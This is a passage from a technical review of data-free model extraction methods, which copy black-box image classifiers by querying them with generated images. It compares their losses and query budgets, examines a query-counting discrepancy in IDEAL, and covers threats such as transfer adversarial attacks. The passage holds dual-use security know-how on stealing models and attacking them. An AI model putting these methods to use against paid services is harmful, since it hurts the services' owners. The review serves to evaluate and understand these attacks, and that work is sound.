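Accuracy depends a good deal on the number of student updates per generator update. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, four to six gave about 91%, but one gave 66.6% and ten gave 76.1%.

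Dual Students follows DFME's schedule but skips the queries DFME uses to estimate gradients, so it should need 71% as many queries even if its images are no better than DFME's. Beetham and colleagues report how many queries each method took to reach three accuracy levels on CIFAR-10 with soft labels.

| Accuracy | DFME | Dual Students | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.57 million | 0.73 |
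| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.54 million | 0.79 |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 6.43 million | 0.56 |

Up to 80% accuracy, leaving out those queries is enough to explain the whole saving. The images themselves seem to be better only at 85%. The counts were read off training curves, so small differences between the ratios may mean little.

### What the triangle inequality proves

Beetham and colleagues justify the second student with a short proof. For any image $x$, add and subtract the teacher's output:

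$$\lVert S_1(x)-S_2(x)\rVert = \lVert (S_1(x)-T(x)) + (T(x)-S_2(x))\rVert \le \lVert S_1(x)-T(x)\rVert + \lVert S_2(x)-T(x)\rVert .$$

The last step is the triangle inequality, which holds for the L1 distance because $|a+b| \le |a|+|b|$ for each class and the distance is a sum over classes. The students' disagreement is therefore a lower bound on their combined error. If they are a distance $D$ apart, at least one is $D/2$ or more from the teacher.

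They then write that increasing the disagreement "ensures" that one of the students gets farther from the teacher. This doesn't follow, because a lower bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls. Suppose the teacher's output is (1, 0) on two images. On the first, both students answer (0, 1), so their disagreement is 0 and their combined error is 4. On the second, one student answers (1, 0) and the other (0.5, 0.5), so their disagreement is 1 and their combined error is 1. The loss favours the second image, although both students are closer to the teacher there.

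The method can miss images on which both students give the same wrong answer, such as the one where both answer (0, 1). When the students agree, the bound guarantees only that their combined error is at least zero. If the generator eventually finds no more disagreement, the students agree on the images it can make, but they could quite possibly still share mistakes because they have the same design and were trained on the same labels.

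### DisGUIDE adds class balance and replay

Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, use nearly the same disagreement loss. For each image and class, they take the standard deviation of the students' probabilities, written $\sigma$ below. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for a batch of $B$ images is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\big(S^{(1)}_k(x_i),\,S^{(2)}_k(x_i)\big).$$

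Because of the minus sign, training the generator to lower the loss increases the disagreement. If the students give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, half the gap between the two probabilities. With two students, the loss is therefore proportional to the L1 distance between their predictions, but the standard deviation also works for three or more.

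DisGUIDE's full generator loss adds the class-balance term, computed from the average of both students' predictions, with a weight of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. Dual Students has no such term, and disagreement alone seems to work poorly with many classes. With hard labels on CIFAR-100, Dual Students reached only 9.8% accuracy after 20 million queries, and Beetham and colleagues found that its images were unevenly spread over the classes. DisGUIDE reached 58.7% with 10 million queries. Class balance may not explain the whole difference, since DisGUIDE also reuses old labels and converts an eighth of its images to greyscale.

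The method keeps up to a million labelled images in a replay memory. After each new batch, the students train on three batches drawn from it at random, so each label is used four times on average. In tests with soft labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 93% whether the memory held 50,000 images or a million. Training on five old batches instead of three raised accuracy by 0.38 points but lengthened the run from about 11 hours to 15. With hard labels, the grey images appeared to add 2.4 points, but the confidence intervals overlap. All these tests used the disagreement loss, so they don't measure its contribution.

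DisGUIDE's published accuracy may also depend on the generator's output having the same range as the teacher's training images. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, DisGUIDE's code scales those images to the generator's output range, −1 to 1. Someone copying a real black-box classifier would rarely know the right range. Without this match, DisGUIDE reached 81.8% in the comparison with MetaDFME, whereas its original paper reports 87.9% with fewer queries.

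Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that both students could settle on the same wrong answers, but they write that this didn't happen in their experiments and suggest starting again if it does. Something very similar happened later in the CaBaGE tests, where the MNIST copies classified every image as a 1. Starting again would hardly have helped, since all nine runs failed in the same way. CaBaGE's class-balanced memory did help, so the teacher must have returned other labels that the students were failing to learn.

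Disagreement is also a poor guide when the students have barely begun to learn, because two random networks differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), DisGUIDE reached 13.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 soft-label queries, only slightly better than guessing.

### Disagreement as a finishing step

Beetham and colleagues also used Dual Students to improve a copy already trained with DFMS-HL, a method whose generator imitates proxy images and balances the classes but is not rewarded for disagreement. They paired this student with an untrained one and a new generator, then ran Dual Students for another million queries. They used only the original student in the final test.

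With hard labels on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06%. A better DFMS-HL student, which copied a different teacher, rose from 85.92% to 88.46%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with hard labels rose much less, from 35.78% to 36.38%.

The comparison would be stronger with a control in which the DFMS-HL student received a million more queries by its original method. But a gain of more than five points from 5% more queries is large for a student that had already finished training. It suggests that DFMS-HL leaves errors that its own images don't reveal but that images chosen for disagreement can. It may therefore be best to start with images that teach the student the rough outline of each class and later use images on which students disagree, though nobody has tested that order with IDEAL.

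### Eight generators and a choice of images

CaBaGE keeps DisGUIDE's two losses and changes how the copier produces, selects and reuses images. Rosenthal and colleagues replace the single generator with eight, each of which makes an eighth of every batch. This takes no more queries and about the same computing time. The copier measures disagreement separately for each image but class balance over the whole batch, so if one generator makes too many cats, the others can lower the balance loss by making fewer.

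The ensemble seems to improve the method. With the class-balanced memory alone, the method significantly beat DisGUIDE in four of 13 settings, and adding the ensemble raised that to eight. On CIFAR-100, with a large teacher and 2 million queries, the ensemble raised accuracy from 39.0% to 43.0%. In a separate test with a larger budget, eight generators did slightly better than 16.

More generator training also helped. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, increasing the generator steps per batch of queries from one to eight added about 3.5 points, with no sign of a peak. IDEAL also improved up to ten steps, so this result doesn't show that seeking disagreement avoids the overfitting seen with IDEAL.

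When a compartment of CaBaGE's memory is full, the copier replaces a randomly chosen image. Each image's weight in the draw is the highest loss in the latest batch minus the image's own loss, so easy images, which have low loss, tend to be replaced first. After each new batch, the students train on 12 old batches, so each label is used 13 times on average.

More replay does not always help. When the teacher was a simple MNIST network, more replay kept improving CaBaGE, but DisGUIDE improved at first and then got worse. When the teacher was a larger network trained on house numbers, more replay made both methods worse.

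CaBaGE's selection step picks the most disputed images in each predicted class. It is nearly a direct test of disagreement, because the generators stay the same and only the choice of images changes. If a class has too few candidates, the step fills half the empty places with the most disputed remaining images and half with random ones. Results were mixed across the 13 settings, and selection lowered accuracy in three of four further tests on benchmarks with 100 or 200 classes. When the generator's training already rewards disagreement, sending only the most disputed images seems to bring no consistent benefit.

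With all three changes, CaBaGE beat a strengthened DisGUIDE, which also had 12 rounds of replay, in ten of the 13 settings. It lost in one, a house-number classifier, by 84.1% to 88.4%, and the differences in the other two were not significant. Rosenthal and colleagues ran each setting nine times and counted a difference as significant if its $p$-value was below 0.05. A strict correction for the 13 comparisons would leave six wins and the one loss. But both methods reward disagreement, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether rewarding disagreement works better than rewarding confidence.

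### Images near the boundary, or just more varied ones?

Pei and colleagues use a single student. Their method, QEDG, keeps the confidence loss and adds two more terms:

$$L_G = L_{\text{conf}} + 5\,L_{\text{harm}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{div}} .$$

The "harmony" loss, $L_{\text{harm}}$, is the variance of the student's predictions across the classes, averaged over images. It is lowest when every class has the same probability, so it should move images towards the decision boundary. The diversity loss, $L_{\text{div}}$, rewards images that differ from one another. The copier chooses the intended classes once per batch and keeps the noise fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can match images to classes. IDEAL's printed procedure doesn't allow this matching.

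With these weights, the harmony loss can't actually outweigh the confidence loss on a ten-class task, assuming that the variance is taken over probabilities. Suppose the student gives the intended class probability $p$ and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The variance is then $(p-0.1)^2/9$, and the two terms add up to

$$-\log p + \frac{5}{9}(p-0.1)^2, \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad -\frac{1}{p} + \frac{10}{9}(p-0.1).$$

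The slope is negative for every $p$ below 1 and reaches zero at $p = 1$. Dividing the remaining probability unequally would only raise the variance, so the sum is still lowest when the student is completely certain. The harmony loss weakens the push towards confidence (at $p = 0.8$ the slope is −0.47 instead of −1.25) but never reverses it.

QEDG also gets more out of each label. If the student and teacher agree on an image, the copier flips or rotates it and assumes the label still applies, without querying the teacher again. Pei and colleagues checked that the teacher's label usually stays the same after such changes. If the two disagree, the student trains on the original image with five times the weight.

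They tested these parts on CIFAR-10. The table gives the student's accuracy.

| Added to the confidence loss | Without flips and rotations | With flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | 31.9% |
| Harmony | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Diversity | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| Harmony and diversity | 38.8% | 43.8% |

The diversity loss raises accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every comparison. The harmony loss lowers accuracy in two of its three comparisons and raises it by 1.9 points in the third. Pei and colleagues explain that the harmony loss, used alone, concentrates images where many classes meet. Still, these results suggest that most of QEDG's success comes from the variety of its images, and they give little support to its argument about the boundary.

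Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, also aim for variety, but they compare images by the student's internal features, $h_i$, instead of their pixels. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \log \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(h_i,h_j)\big),$$

where sim measures similarity. Lowering it pushes every pair of images in the batch apart, and the exponential puts most weight on the pairs that are most alike. The idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains networks by comparing examples with one another.

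SCME is unclear about its other generator loss. The text describes comparing the student's predictions with randomly chosen classes, which sounds like the confidence loss, but the printed formula sums the negative entropy of each separate prediction, so it would favour images on which the student is undecided.

Before sending images to the teacher, the copier blends random pairs, a technique called Mixup, to try to bring them closer to the teacher's decision boundaries. In a test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on 10,000 images, the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities averaged 0.95 without blending and 0.87 with it, so the teacher was still very sure of most blended images. Variety made a more visible difference. A CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most images from the 2022 method behind IDEAL "deer", whereas SCME's images covered the classes much more evenly. In the SCME researchers'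 component test, the student did best with both the contrast between images and the blending.

All five methods train the generator without querying the teacher, though they differ in what the gradient passes through.

| Method | What the generator's loss rewards | Source of the generator's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Students | disagreement | two students |
| DisGUIDE | disagreement and class balance | two students |
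| CaBaGE | disagreement and class balance | two students |
| QEDG | confidence, harmony and varied images | one student, and direct comparison of images |
| SCME | varied features, and an entropy term | one student |

### Learning how many classes there are

Most of these methods assume that the copier knows how many classes the teacher has. A service that returns only a label such as "cat" doesn't reveal this number. Beetham and colleagues tried copying a teacher without knowing it in 2023, with Dual Students, although Rosenthal and colleagues later presented CaBaGE as the first method that doesn't need it.

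Like Dual Students, CaBaGE adds an output to each student whenever the teacher returns a label it hasn't returned before. It also adds a compartment to its memory, shrinks the others to make room, and lowers the weight on class balance. That weight is 0.36 with one known class, 0.2 with ten and 0.036 with a hundred, close to the values that DisGUIDE sets by hand.

The generator can't target a class for which the students have no output yet. At the start, if the teacher has returned only one label, each student has a single output and gives it a probability of 1 for every image. The students can't disagree and both losses are flat, so the generator gets no gradient and the next class has to turn up by chance. Later, disagreement may indirectly help find new classes, since the students are more likely to disagree on an image unlike any they have trained on.

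Not knowing the number of classes lowered Dual Students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under four points. Rosenthal and colleagues used the unknown-class setting in all their hard-label tests of CaBaGE, so the effect there is unclear, but it can't have been severe. On CIFAR-100, CaBaGE reached 64.45% accuracy with 10 million hard-label queries. The test set has equal numbers of each class, and a student gets every image of an undiscovered class wrong, so the copier must have found at least 65 of the 100 classes.

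## How good are the copies, and how many queries did they really take?

In its published results, IDEAL copies simple classifiers well but harder ones only roughly. Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven benchmarks, always with hard labels, and averaged the results over three runs. The table lists one teacher for each benchmark. LeNet is a small early network, and the numbers after VGG and ResNet are layer counts.

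| Benchmark | Teacher's design | Stated queries | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 25,000 | 99.27% | 96.32% | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 100,000 | 90.23% | 83.92% | 0.93 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 100,000 | 95.28% | 87.65% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 93.85% | 68.82% | 0.73 |
| ImageNet subset | VGG-16 | 250,000 | 78.53% | 57.95% | 0.74 |
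| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 2 million | 89.45% | 36.96% | 0.41 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 2 million | 64.53% | 27.95% | 0.43 |

The student falls further behind the teacher on the benchmarks with 100 or 200 classes, even though their query budgets are much larger. On CIFAR-100, the student classifies 37% of images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing and 89% for the teacher, so it can't replace the teacher. The student's accuracy also depends on the teacher's design. When the MNIST teacher was a simple fully connected network, the student reached only 88.4%, although that teacher was just one point less accurate than LeNet.

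### A fiftieth of DFME's queries

The abstract of the IDEAL paper claims that IDEAL beats DFME by 5.83 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 2% as many queries. In the test behind this claim, IDEAL reached 63.77% with 200,000 queries and DFME reached 57.94% with 10 million.

DFME received only hard labels in this test, although its gradient estimates depend on small changes in the teacher's probabilities. With soft labels, the DFME paper reports reaching about 85% with 10 million queries. The comparison is therefore reasonable for services that return only the top class, but it doesn't show that IDEAL beats DFME in the setting DFME was designed for.

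DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies a great deal with the labels, the budget and the loss.

| Who ran DFME | Labels | Queries | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | soft | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | soft | 250,000 | 51.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | hard | 250,000 | 37.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | hard | 10 million | 57.9% |
| Beetham and colleagues, cross-entropy | hard | 20 million | 56.4% |
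| Beetham and colleagues, margin loss | hard | 20 million | 68.4% |

Using hard labels and cross-entropy, Beetham and colleagues got a result for DFME close to the 57.9% in the IDEAL paper, so Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have run DFME badly. But DFME did 12 points better with a margin loss, which only requires the teacher's class to outscore the others by a set amount. This beats IDEAL's 63.77%, though with 100 times IDEAL's stated number of queries. The main argument for IDEAL over DFME is therefore its low query count, which is disputed.

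### One query counted, several sent

Rosenthal and colleagues compared IDEAL's released code with the IDEAL paper while preparing their tests of CaBaGE. They found that the code randomly alters its stored images before sending them to the teacher. It can send several versions of the same image, but the paper counts them all as one query.

For most of the benchmarks, the only alteration is a mirror-image flip, so each image has two possible versions. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the program also shifts the image. It adds a border four pixels wide, which turns a 32×32 image into a 40×40 one, and then cuts out a random 32×32 window. The window can start at any of nine positions across and nine down. With the flip, that makes

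$$9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$$

possible versions, one of which is the original image.

In their main text, Rosenthal and colleagues write that the extra queries multiply the CIFAR budgets by 162. Their appendix is more careful and says only that the teacher "may be queried" with each version. The appendix is right, because altering an image doesn't add a query unless the program sends the same image again. If it sends an image $n$ times and picks a version at random each time, the expected number of different versions is

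$$162\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{161}{162}\right)^{n}\right).$$

Sending an image 10 times gives about 9.7 different versions on average, and sending it 100 times gives about 75. Producing all 162 takes about 918 attempts on average. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report how often the program sends each image, so each counted query stands for at most 162 different images, but the true multiplier is unknown. A service that charges for every request could bill for more than 162 requests per counted query, unless the copier saved the labels and never sent the same version twice.

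IDEAL's stated count for CIFAR-10 is 250,000 queries, but the ceiling is 40.5 million. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each. At that price, the CIFAR-10 copy would cost $1,250 by the stated count and about $200,000 at the ceiling. For MNIST, the ceiling is 50,000 queries, which hardly changes the cost.

IDEAL would still have used fewer queries than DFME even after a fairly large correction to its count. Its 200,000 counted queries would equal DFME's 10 million if the teacher received 50 versions of each image. With fewer versions, IDEAL would keep an advantage, although it would be smaller than fiftyfold.

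As of September 2025, the front page of IDEAL's code repository carried no correction or reply and still included Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method queries the teacher "only once for each sample". This could be literally true if every altered copy counts as a new sample, but the number of samples would then exceed the stated budget.

### The rerun without altered copies

Rosenthal and colleagues removed the alterations from IDEAL's code and ran it again to hold it to its stated query budget. They also ran DisGUIDE and CaBaGE with the same numbers of queries. The table gives the students' accuracy.

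| Benchmark and teacher | Possible versions of each image | IDEAL, published | IDEAL, rerun | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 96.32% | 86.40% | 91.23% | 94.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 83.92% | 27.80% | 59.43% | 68.72% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 2 | 87.65% | 72.60% | 75.83% | 78.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 162 | 68.82% | 20.40% | 18.05% | 26.03% |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 2 | 57.95% | 20.50% | 31.01% | 37.04% |
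| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 162 | 36.96% | 7.94% | 32.65% | 43.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 2 | 27.95% | 4.93% | 11.87% | 15.36% |

In the rerun, IDEAL's accuracy fell on every dataset, by 48 points on CIFAR-10. If these figures replaced the published ones in IDEAL's own comparison, it would no longer be the best method on several benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues report that DFME reached 37.9% on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and 56.8% on Fashion-MNIST, both about twice IDEAL's rerun accuracy. IDEAL would still lead DFME on MNIST and SVHN.

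However, the miscounted queries can't easily explain all of the fall in accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, where each image has only two versions, accuracy dropped by 56 points, more than on CIFAR-10, where each image has 162. Doubling the number of queries is very unlikely to triple a student's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 40 times as many queries raised DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 20 points. Something else must have changed between the published runs and the rerun, and there are several candidates.

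The most obvious is the loss of variety in the training images. Flipping and shifting images is a standard way to get more out of a small training set, even when the new versions aren't labeled separately. Removing the alterations therefore removed both this benefit and the extra queries. Two other tests would separate the two effects. The copier could keep the alterations but reuse the original image's label, as Pei and colleagues do in QEDG, which takes no extra queries. Or the copier could send every altered image to the teacher, count each one as a query, and stop at 250,000. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report either test or what the unmodified program achieved on their teachers, so the published accuracy may be hard to reproduce even with the extra queries.

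The students also differed. Zhang and colleagues copied the ResNet-34 CIFAR-10 teacher into a smaller ResNet-18, while the rerun used the same design for student and teacher on every benchmark except CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This difference could greatly affect accuracy. On MNIST, with the larger AlexNet as the teacher, IDEAL's published student was a LeNet and reached 96.5%, while the rerun's student was another AlexNet and reached 66.3%. DisGUIDE's student also did far worse with AlexNet than with LeNet (18.1% against 91.2%), so AlexNet may be hard to train on so few queries.

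Rosenthal and colleagues couldn't easily obtain the original teachers, so they trained new ones and chose versions with similar accuracy. The teacher accuracies they list match the published ones to the second decimal in all 13 settings outside CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Newly trained networks wouldn't be expected to match that closely, so the table may repeat the published figures. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-34 teacher was weaker, at 77.5% against the published 89.5%.

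They ran IDEAL with one random seed and the other two methods with three. Small differences are therefore unreliable, such as IDEAL's two-point lead over DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, where DisGUIDE's 95% confidence interval was ±6 points. But one bad seed is unlikely to explain large falls on all seven benchmarks.

Vo and colleagues got better results when they reran IDEAL, reaching 97.0% on MNIST, slightly above the published figure. If they used the released code unchanged, their query count may also leave out the flipped copies. But MNIST is weak evidence either way, since pure noise does almost as well there.

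So the published CIFAR-10 accuracy of 68.8% shouldn't be attributed to 250,000 queries. The rerun's 20.4% is also a poor estimate of what IDEAL could achieve with that many, because flips and shifts, which need no extra queries, might well recover part of the difference.

### Equal budgets, small and large

CaBaGE beat both DisGUIDE and the rerun IDEAL in all 17 combinations of benchmark and teacher that Rosenthal and colleagues tested at small budgets. On CIFAR-100 it also beat IDEAL's published accuracy, although its teacher was weaker. DisGUIDE beat the rerun IDEAL in 11 of the 17.

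These margins depend partly on how often each method reuses its labels. When Rosenthal and colleagues gave DisGUIDE as much replay as CaBaGE uses, its accuracy against an AlexNet teacher rose from 19.4% to 64.0% on SVHN and from 18.9% to 43.1% on the ImageNet subset. So most of CaBaGE's lead in those two settings came from extra training on old labels, which any of these methods could add without more queries.

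CaBaGE, the best of the three, still made poor copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers on a small budget. With 250,000 hard labels, it reached 26.0% when copying the ResNet-34 teacher and 33.4% when copying AlexNet. Results are very different with millions of queries. In the next table, the CIFAR-10 teacher is a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the soft-label teacher is a ResNet-34 with 77.5% accuracy, while DisGUIDE's hard-label test used a ResNet-18 teacher.

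| Benchmark and labels | Queries | DisGUIDE's accuracy | CaBaGE's accuracy | DisGUIDE's fidelity | CaBaGE's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hard | 8 million | 87.93% | 89.28% | 89.38% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-10, soft | 20 million | 94.02% | 94.36% | 96.82% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 10 million | 58.72% | 64.45% | 63.91% | 70.54% |
| CIFAR-100, soft | 10 million | 69.47% | 75.96% | 77.64% | 89.56% |

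With 8 million hard labels, CaBaGE's student reached 89.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 0.93 times the teacher's accuracy. It passed DisGUIDE's final accuracy after about 6.3 million queries. The reduction in queries was much larger with soft labels on CIFAR-100, where CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE's 10-million-query accuracy with 2.4 million queries.

The difference between accuracy and fidelity is clearest in CaBaGE's soft-label copy of the CIFAR-100 classifier. The copy was 98% as accurate as the teacher but disagreed with it on about one test image in ten.

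In 2025, MetaDFME reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10 with 10 million hard labels, compared with CaBaGE's 89.3% with 8 million, but the two results may not be directly comparable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* tested MetaDFME without the matched pixel range that may have raised DisGUIDE's published accuracy. CaBaGE's large-budget tests follow DisGUIDE's settings exactly, so its accuracy may depend on the same match. On MNIST, MetaDFME beat DisGUIDE by 10.3 points, a surprisingly wide margin on such an easy benchmark.

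### Published figures that later tests didn't match

Like IDEAL, DFMS-HL was less accurate when someone else ran it. Beetham and colleagues trained it against their own CIFAR-10 teacher, a ResNet-34, and got 79.6%. They compare this with a published 85.9%, but that figure is for a ResNet-18 teacher. Sanyal and colleagues report 84.5% for a ResNet-34 teacher with nearly the same accuracy as theirs, so the gap is 4.9 points, not 6.3. On CIFAR-100, the rerun reached 35.8%, compared with a published 43.6%.

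For the soft-label version of DFMS-HL, Beetham and colleagues report 88.5% in their main results and 83.0% in the supplement, apparently for the same test. Sanyal and colleagues had published 91.2%. The discrepancy within Beetham and colleagues' paper matters because they then used their own method to raise this student to 89.4%, a gain of 0.9 points from the first figure or 6.4 from the second.

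A doubtful baseline can also spread from paper to paper. Sanyal and colleagues list MAZE at 45.6% on CIFAR-10, a figure from Truong and colleagues' failed attempt to reproduce it. That is about half the accuracy reported in the original MAZE paper. Someone who read only the later comparison would conclude that MAZE works poorly.

The abstract of *DisGUIDE* claims an improvement of 18.48 points over earlier work with hard labels on CIFAR-100. However, the paper gives the earlier accuracy as 43.56%, and Rosenthal and colleagues later quote DisGUIDE's accuracy as 58.72%, a difference of only 15.16 points. Both improvements are large, but they can't come from the same pair of results.

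### Diffusion images and an implausibly strong baseline

The newest methods try to learn more from a small number of queries by starting with realistic images. *DiMEx* (2026) searches the internal codes from which Stable Diffusion produces images for ones that leave the teacher uncertain. It also queries the teacher with images made from slight variations of those codes, so that the student learns how the teacher's answers vary nearby. The table compares its fidelity with DFME's on hard labels. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes.

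| Benchmark | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 | DiMEx, 10,000 | DFME, 10,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 | DFME, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 35.6% | 81.5% | 75.2% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 25.1% | 68.9% | 62.3% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 82.1% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 12.4% | 71.4% | 35.6% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 18.0% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

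DiMEx is clearly ahead early on in every benchmark, but DFME overtakes it on three of the five by 100,000 queries. Much of the early lead may come from using natural-looking pictures. Knockoff Nets, an older method that sends the teacher real photographs, reached 45.2% on SVHN and 35.4% on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries. DiMEx scored six or seven points higher than Knockoff Nets and about 16 points higher than DFME.

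It is unclear how DiMEx's search works when the teacher returns hard labels. The search scores each picture by the teacher's indecision, measured as the entropy of its output. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero. By the published formula, every picture would get the same score, leaving nothing to guide the search. The hard-label results may therefore reflect Stable Diffusion's pictures and the small variations on them more than the search. Soft labels do give the search usable scores, and fidelity after 2,000 queries was higher with them, at 65.4% on SVHN and 58.3% on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that the search works, because soft labels also help the student directly.

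The DFME figures are even harder to accept. In this comparison, DFME agreed with the CIFAR-10 teacher on 85.2% of images after 100,000 hard labels. Zhang and colleagues got 37.9% accuracy from DFME with 250,000 labels, and Beetham and colleagues got 68.4% at best with 20 million. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but they can't differ that much unless the teacher is often wrong. The teachers in *DiMEx* started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which might make them easier to copy. The paper doesn't test whether this explains such a large difference, and it doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

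In a different diffusion paper from 2025, DisGUIDE, which is normally stronger than DFME, reached 13.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 soft labels. In *DiMEx*, DFME reached 33.5% after only 2,000. The comparisons within *DiMEx* may still be informative because all its methods were tested on the same teachers, but its figures shouldn't be compared with those from other papers.

### What would make the results comparable

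Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) sort methods for copying image classifiers by which of four kinds of data the copier has, which of three kinds of output the teacher returns, and whether the copier uses the same network design as the teacher. They argue that a fair comparison has to stay within one of the 24 resulting combinations. Of the 47 papers they reviewed, no more than 11 fall into any single combination, and a quarter of the combinations have no papers.

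By this standard, DFME with soft labels and IDEAL with hard labels belong in different groups. The published IDEAL result on CIFAR-10 and the rerun also belong in different groups, because the student and teacher had the same design only in the rerun.

The scheme has a weakness with generated images, because it counts a method as data-free if the student never trains on real images, even if the generator did. DiMEx would therefore share a category with IDEAL, although DiMEx's generator is pre-trained. Oliynyk and colleagues recognise this and ask researchers to report any pre-trained models separately. At present, only seven of the 47 papers specify whether the teacher was pre-trained, and 18 specify whether the student was.

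They also distinguish the query budget, the most queries a copier may use, from the number a method needs. A method with a budget of 20 million might stop improving at 12 million. To compare tasks of different sizes, they divide the number of queries by the number of images in the teacher's training set. Data-free methods with budgets in the millions typically use at least 100 queries per training image. CaBaGE's 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 come to 160 per image. IDEAL's stated budget comes to five per image, which would be exceptional, while its ceiling of 40.5 million comes to 810.

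Their recommendations include reporting fidelity as well as accuracy, giving the teacher's accuracy, testing each part of a method separately, and counting any queries used to label a validation set, the images on which a copier checks progress. Zhang and colleagues give the teachers' accuracies and test the parts of IDEAL, but they don't report fidelity. They also use real test images to choose the number of generator steps. A copier without such images would have to guess the number or use additional queries, not included in the reported count, to label another set.

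Oliynyk and colleagues also ask for public code, and the dispute over IDEAL supports their request. Rosenthal and colleagues could trace the discrepancy to a few lines because Zhang and colleagues had released their program. Nobody could do the same for MAZE when Truong and colleagues failed to match its results. The recommendations omit one simple safeguard, a counter attached to the teacher that goes up by one for every image the teacher classifies. It would have recorded each flipped or shifted copy, whatever the rest of the program counted as a query.

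## What danger does this pose to models in use?

Someone who copies a model may want to stop paying for it, to practise attacks on it, or to learn about the data behind it. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal and colleagues call the first aim theft and the other two reconnaissance. Most published copies of harder classifiers aren't accurate enough to replace a paid service, but a mediocre copy may be good enough for practising attacks.

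### Copying to avoid paying

Copying a classifier takes paid queries, so it saves money only for a heavy user. Someone who makes 8 million queries to build a copy breaks even after running about 8 million of their own images through it, whatever the price per query. If the copier sells access to the copy, its customers' images count towards that total, and the original's owner may lose those customers.

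*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that researchers have understated the cost of copying a classifier. The copier also has to pay for computing, and the more sophisticated methods often take more expertise than training one from scratch. The paper still calls copying a significant threat to paid services.

Data-free copying makes less sense where suitable pictures are easy to find, because the copier could pay people to label them and train a model without the teacher. It makes more sense when the training data is private, as with medical scans, but most tests have used public collections of very small photographs. Beetham and colleagues wrote in 2023 that misuse of data-free copying was "not an immediate concern" because the methods scaled poorly to more valuable problems. Accuracy on 100-class benchmarks has risen considerably since then, but those benchmarks are still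 very different from commercial use.

### Practising attacks on the copy

An attacker can use the student's gradients to make adversarial examples and send the teacher only the finished images. Researchers call this a transfer attack. It works if the alteration that fools the student also fools the teacher, and the attacker can discard images that fail on the student without the teacher's owner seeing them.

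Beetham and colleagues tested such attacks on their CIFAR-10 teacher. They let each pixel value change by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, because larger changes succeeded almost every time and hid the differences between methods. An untargeted attack succeeds if the teacher predicts any wrong class. The table gives success rates for attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and for attacks that take a single step.

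| Student used for the attack | Many steps, hard labels | Many steps, soft labels | One step, hard labels | One step, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 54.7% | 83.6% | 39.2% | 56.8% |
| Dual Students | 62.2% | 91.0% | 44.6% | 62.4% |
| DFMS-HL or its soft-label version | 72.4% | 82.0% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| The same, then Dual Students | 73.1% | 81.0% | 50.4% | 55.0% |

Many-step attacks built from the teacher's own gradients fooled it 96.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for attacks built from a separate model trained on the teacher's real data. Attacks built from the hard-label students trained without gradient estimates from the teacher succeeded 62% to 73% of the time. Attacks built from DFME's student did no better than those from the model trained on real data.

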